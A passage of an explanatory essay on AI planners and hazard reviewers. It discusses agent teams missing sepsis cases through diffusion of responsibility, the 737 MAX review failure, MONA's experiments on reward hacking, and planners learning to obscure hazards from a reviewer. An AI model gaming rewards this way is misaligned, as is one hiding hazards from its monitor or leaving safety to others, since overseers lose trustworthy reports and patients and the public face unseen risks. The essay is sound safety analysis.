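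Using a different method changes which hazards are hard to find. For example, an FMEA would cover the reactor's temperature sensor, which a HAZOP could miss. Trials and laboratory tests can also expose hazards that every reviewer overlooked. A general request for criticism didn't reveal the omissions in Litvak's papers, but a checklist of what a paper should contain might have. Each method requires another round of work, and only some plans can be tested.

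A developer can test whether a particular reviewer is different enough by collecting hazards that the planner has missed, from accidents, trials and expert reviews, and counting how many the reviewer finds. This doesn't require a separate estimate of *r*. It works for common hazards, but rare catastrophes provide too few cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. In aviation, the usual limit for critical systems is one failure in a billion hours, and nobody can run a test long enough to see how often two such systems fail together.

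## How being reviewed changes the planner

The calculations so far have assumed that review doesn't change how the planner behaves, but it may. The planner may take less care because safety has become someone else's job, or it may learn to write plans that pass review instead of plans that are safe.

By the earlier arithmetic, a reviewer that finds half of the hazards does no good if the planner becomes twice as careless.

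### When safety is someone else's job

There is some evidence that AI agents take less care when they share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

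The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients. Even a perfect program that stayed within budget would miss half the cases. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. The researchers used a single agent's choice as the standard.

Each team had eight coders and a project manager who divided the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict from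 one task how much care a team will take on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84 percent of the gap. On the news task they account for only 16 percent, and that figure is statistically uncertain. The researchers did not experimentally vary the behaviors, so the 84 percent doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

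The researchers then tried to make the teams more careful. This table shows how many points some of the changes added to a team's average safety score, with the single agent's advantage for comparison:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Document stating the safety requirements | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
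| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file in it. This role alone helped a great deal with sepsis but hardly at all with news. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious without making them test more.

Reviews did not reliably close the gap on either task. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. One likely reason is that a reviewer received one coder's piece at a time and could only approve it or send it back. The power to fix problems was not enough either, since the sepsis teams did not reliably improve when the researchers told every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system and fix any problem they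 saw. The safety lead had the whole program and the power to change it, and could not leave the problem to anyone else.

This is only indirect evidence about separating planning from review. No agent in the study was told to leave safety to a reviewer, and all the models were Anthropic's. Still, a reviewer who can only comment on a plan is more like the study's unsuccessful reviewers than its safety lead. The lead's authority was closer to what the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA's engineers, except that the lead belonged to the team and could repair the design.

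### An airliner that passed its review

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both planes had flight control software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up at steep angles. MCAS moved the horizontal surface of the tail to push the nose back down. In both accidents, it did so repeatedly because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

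Boeing assessed this hazard itself. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that manufacturers carry out such assessments and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews and accepts them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the procedure they had memorized. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to rate unintended MCAS operation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

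Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. On the Indonesian plane's previous flight, the crew switched off the electric control of the tail surface after several unwanted movements and landed safely. The next day's crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes before losing control.

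The temperature sensor in the invented reactor had the same weakness, since one fault both caused the danger and interfered with the warning. Boeing's test began with the movement and left out its cause, so it could not reveal the weakness. FAA (2021) later listed the use of a single sensor as the original design's first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

In March 2016, after the first assessment, Boeing also decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the change in a simulator and that Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training, who also needed to know, told investigators that they did not, according to Courthouse News. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA representative who approved the changes also said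 nobody had explained them.

The FAA depended on Boeing to identify which parts of the 737 MAX deserved attention. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA did not emphasize it. The assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react, according to The Columbian. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

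Some of the people checking Boeing's work were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf. AIN (2019) reported that an international panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them. Reviewers with more independence might have resisted such pressure, but they would still have needed to know what had changed and to question assumptions that the rules allowed.

An AI planner could end up in a similar position without anyone intending it. If reviewers look less closely at plans described as minor modifications, and developers reward plans that pass, training will favor plans described that way.

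### Training on one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a training method that could remove part of this incentive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses mainly on multi-step cases, where an early action makes it easier to earn an undeserved reward later.

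Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. In the ordinary version, an action gets credit for what happens afterward:

credit for an action = immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

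In outline, the training works like this:

1. The planner takes one step, such as writing one part of a plan.
2. An overseer judges how useful that step is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. The developers adjust the planner according to the immediate reward and this judgment.
4. The planner takes its next step, and the result of that step has no effect on the credit for the first.

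Suppose a planner for the invented reactor first chooses which faults to simulate and then designs the cooling system. Ordinary training could reward it for choosing easy faults, because almost any design would then pass. Under MONA, the reward for choosing faults depends only on how good the overseer thinks that choice is. An overseer who noticed that the list left out a loss of water would approve of it less. One who didn't notice might approve of a bad list, but the planner would get no extra reward later for having made its own test easy.

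In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs, although both kinds of training used the same rewards.

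In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, and then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

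The third experiment was a simple game in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The program could score twice if it first used a box to block the camera's view. In one version of the experiment, ordinary training produced a program that cheated in 91.5 percent of games and played as intended in 7.7 percent. A program trained with MONA never cheated and played as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

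### The overseer has to see ahead

As the two formulas show, the planner in ordinary training learns from experience what its actions lead to, while in MONA the overseer has to estimate this in advance. The planner may still know a lot about distant consequences, but training no longer rewards it for using that knowledge in ways the overseer doesn't value.

In the box game, the researchers calculated perfect approval from a strategy that already played as intended, so the overseer in effect knew how to play before training began. When they added errors to the approval, the program performed worse, and it needed credit for more than one step ahead to do well. Looking further ahead helped it finish the task but made cheating more likely.

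The method also limits the planner, which is unlikely to discover a long strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which it played a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would not have approved of the move, so a planner trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly reflects how well an expert could continue after each step, a perfectly trained MONA planner does at least as well as the expert. It can also do better. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

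Letting the overseer see how plans turn out would be an easy way to improve its foresight, but this can undo the benefit. In another test on the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make each decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The planner again learned to convey nationality through tone. The same could happen if developers trained the hospital's planner on the results of trial runs. Trials are a good way to decide whether to carry out a plan, but if a trial only counts records, a planner trained on its results could learn to get the count right while mixing up patients.

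In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the box game with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict whether an action was part of intended play and another to predict whether it was part of cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the program never cheated but played as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

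This was a small pilot with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer stops a capable planner from cheating. More training could improve the program's play or bring the cheating back.

MONA is worse for the claim about total world modeling than a reviewer that only reads finished plans. Its overseer has to judge each step before the plan is complete and know what would help as well as what would harm. The overseer therefore needs much of the knowledge that separating planning from review was supposed to leave with the planner.

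### Advice that has no reason to flatter

Drexler addresses a different incentive. An adviser who wants a particular result also wants the client to take the advice, and so has a reason to exaggerate its benefits and play down its risks. Drexler proposes judging AI advice by the results it would have if the client accepted it.

Here is an invented example in which a planner can submit either of two reports on a cooling system:

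| Report | Value if built | Chance that the client accepts | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better design, risks described plainly | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Worse design, risks played down | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

A planner that maximizes the expected result, counting a rejected plan as zero, submits the second report. A planner that maximizes the design's value if it is built submits the first, because it ignores the chance of acceptance. The same would apply if the reviewer, rather than the client, had to accept the plan.

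This removes the planner's reason to seek acceptance, but it doesn't make the plan safe. If the measure of value leaves out the harm from a runaway reaction, the planner may still choose a design that allows one. Drexler says avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. The planner also has no incentive to describe risks well, so developers would have to reward accurate descriptions separately.

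Training could easily bring back the planner's incentive to be persuasive. Clients build only the plans they accept, so a developer who trains the planner on real results has no result for a rejected plan. If the developer counts a rejection as a failure, the planner gains by being persuasive. Leaving rejected plans out avoids this, but accepted plans may not be typical. If only clients with unusually safe sites accept a risky design, its results will look better than they would elsewhere.

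Drexler adds that competition can have the same effect without any mistake in training. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular adviser may be the one whose advice is most appealing, even when that advice is harmful.

Drexler's method and MONA protect against different risks. Drexler's planner gains from results but not from approval, so it could learn a long strategy that only appears to produce good results. A MONA planner gains from approval instead of later results, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment of its current step.

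### When the reviewer's verdict becomes the reward

A developer with an automatic reviewer will be tempted to train the planner on the reviewer's verdicts, since they are an easy source of feedback. Some of the effects would be good. For example, a planner that loses reward whenever it omits a low-flow alarm should learn to include one.

But a planner gets the same reward for removing a hazard as for describing it in a way the reviewer doesn't recognize. Suppose a planner leaves 20 hazards in a plan and the reviewer can find 10 of them. Before training, someone removes those 10, and 10 remain. Now suppose the developer trains the planner until the reviewer has no objections, and it learns to remove five of the 10 and to obscure the other five:

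| | Hazards in the plan | Reviewer finds | Hazards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on verdicts | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on verdicts | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The planner has become safer on its own, but planner and reviewer together leave more hazards than before. The reviewer also finds nothing, so anyone who judged the arrangement by the review's findings would think it had improved. In the earlier calculation on shared errors, this means training has pushed the correlation between the planner's misses and the reviewer's toward 1. If the planner had learned to remove all 10 hazards that the reviewer used to catch, the other 10 would remain, as before training, and the reviewer would still find none of them. In either case, a measurement of *d* from before the training would be out of date.

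Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Their method, MONA, addresses only reward hacking that takes several steps, so it would not prevent a planner from learning to evade its reviewer if the planner submits the whole plan as a single step. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a hazard reviewer, that would mean approving a plan in small pieces, much as a HAZOP team works through nodes, but the reviewer could still miss a hazard that arises between two pieces.

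Repeated rounds of review can select for plans whose hazards the reviewer misses, even without training. If a reviewer catches a hazardous plan 90 percent of the time, and a planner submits ten different hazardous plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. This assumes the reviewer's misses are independent.

A developer could keep a second reviewer whose verdicts are never used in training, and use it to check whether the planner has become safer or only better at satisfying the first reviewer. This works only if the second reviewer can find hazards that the first one misses, and if the developer doesn't use its verdicts to choose between planners. Someone who trains ten planners and keeps the one that the second reviewer rates highest has started to select for hazards that this reviewer misses too.
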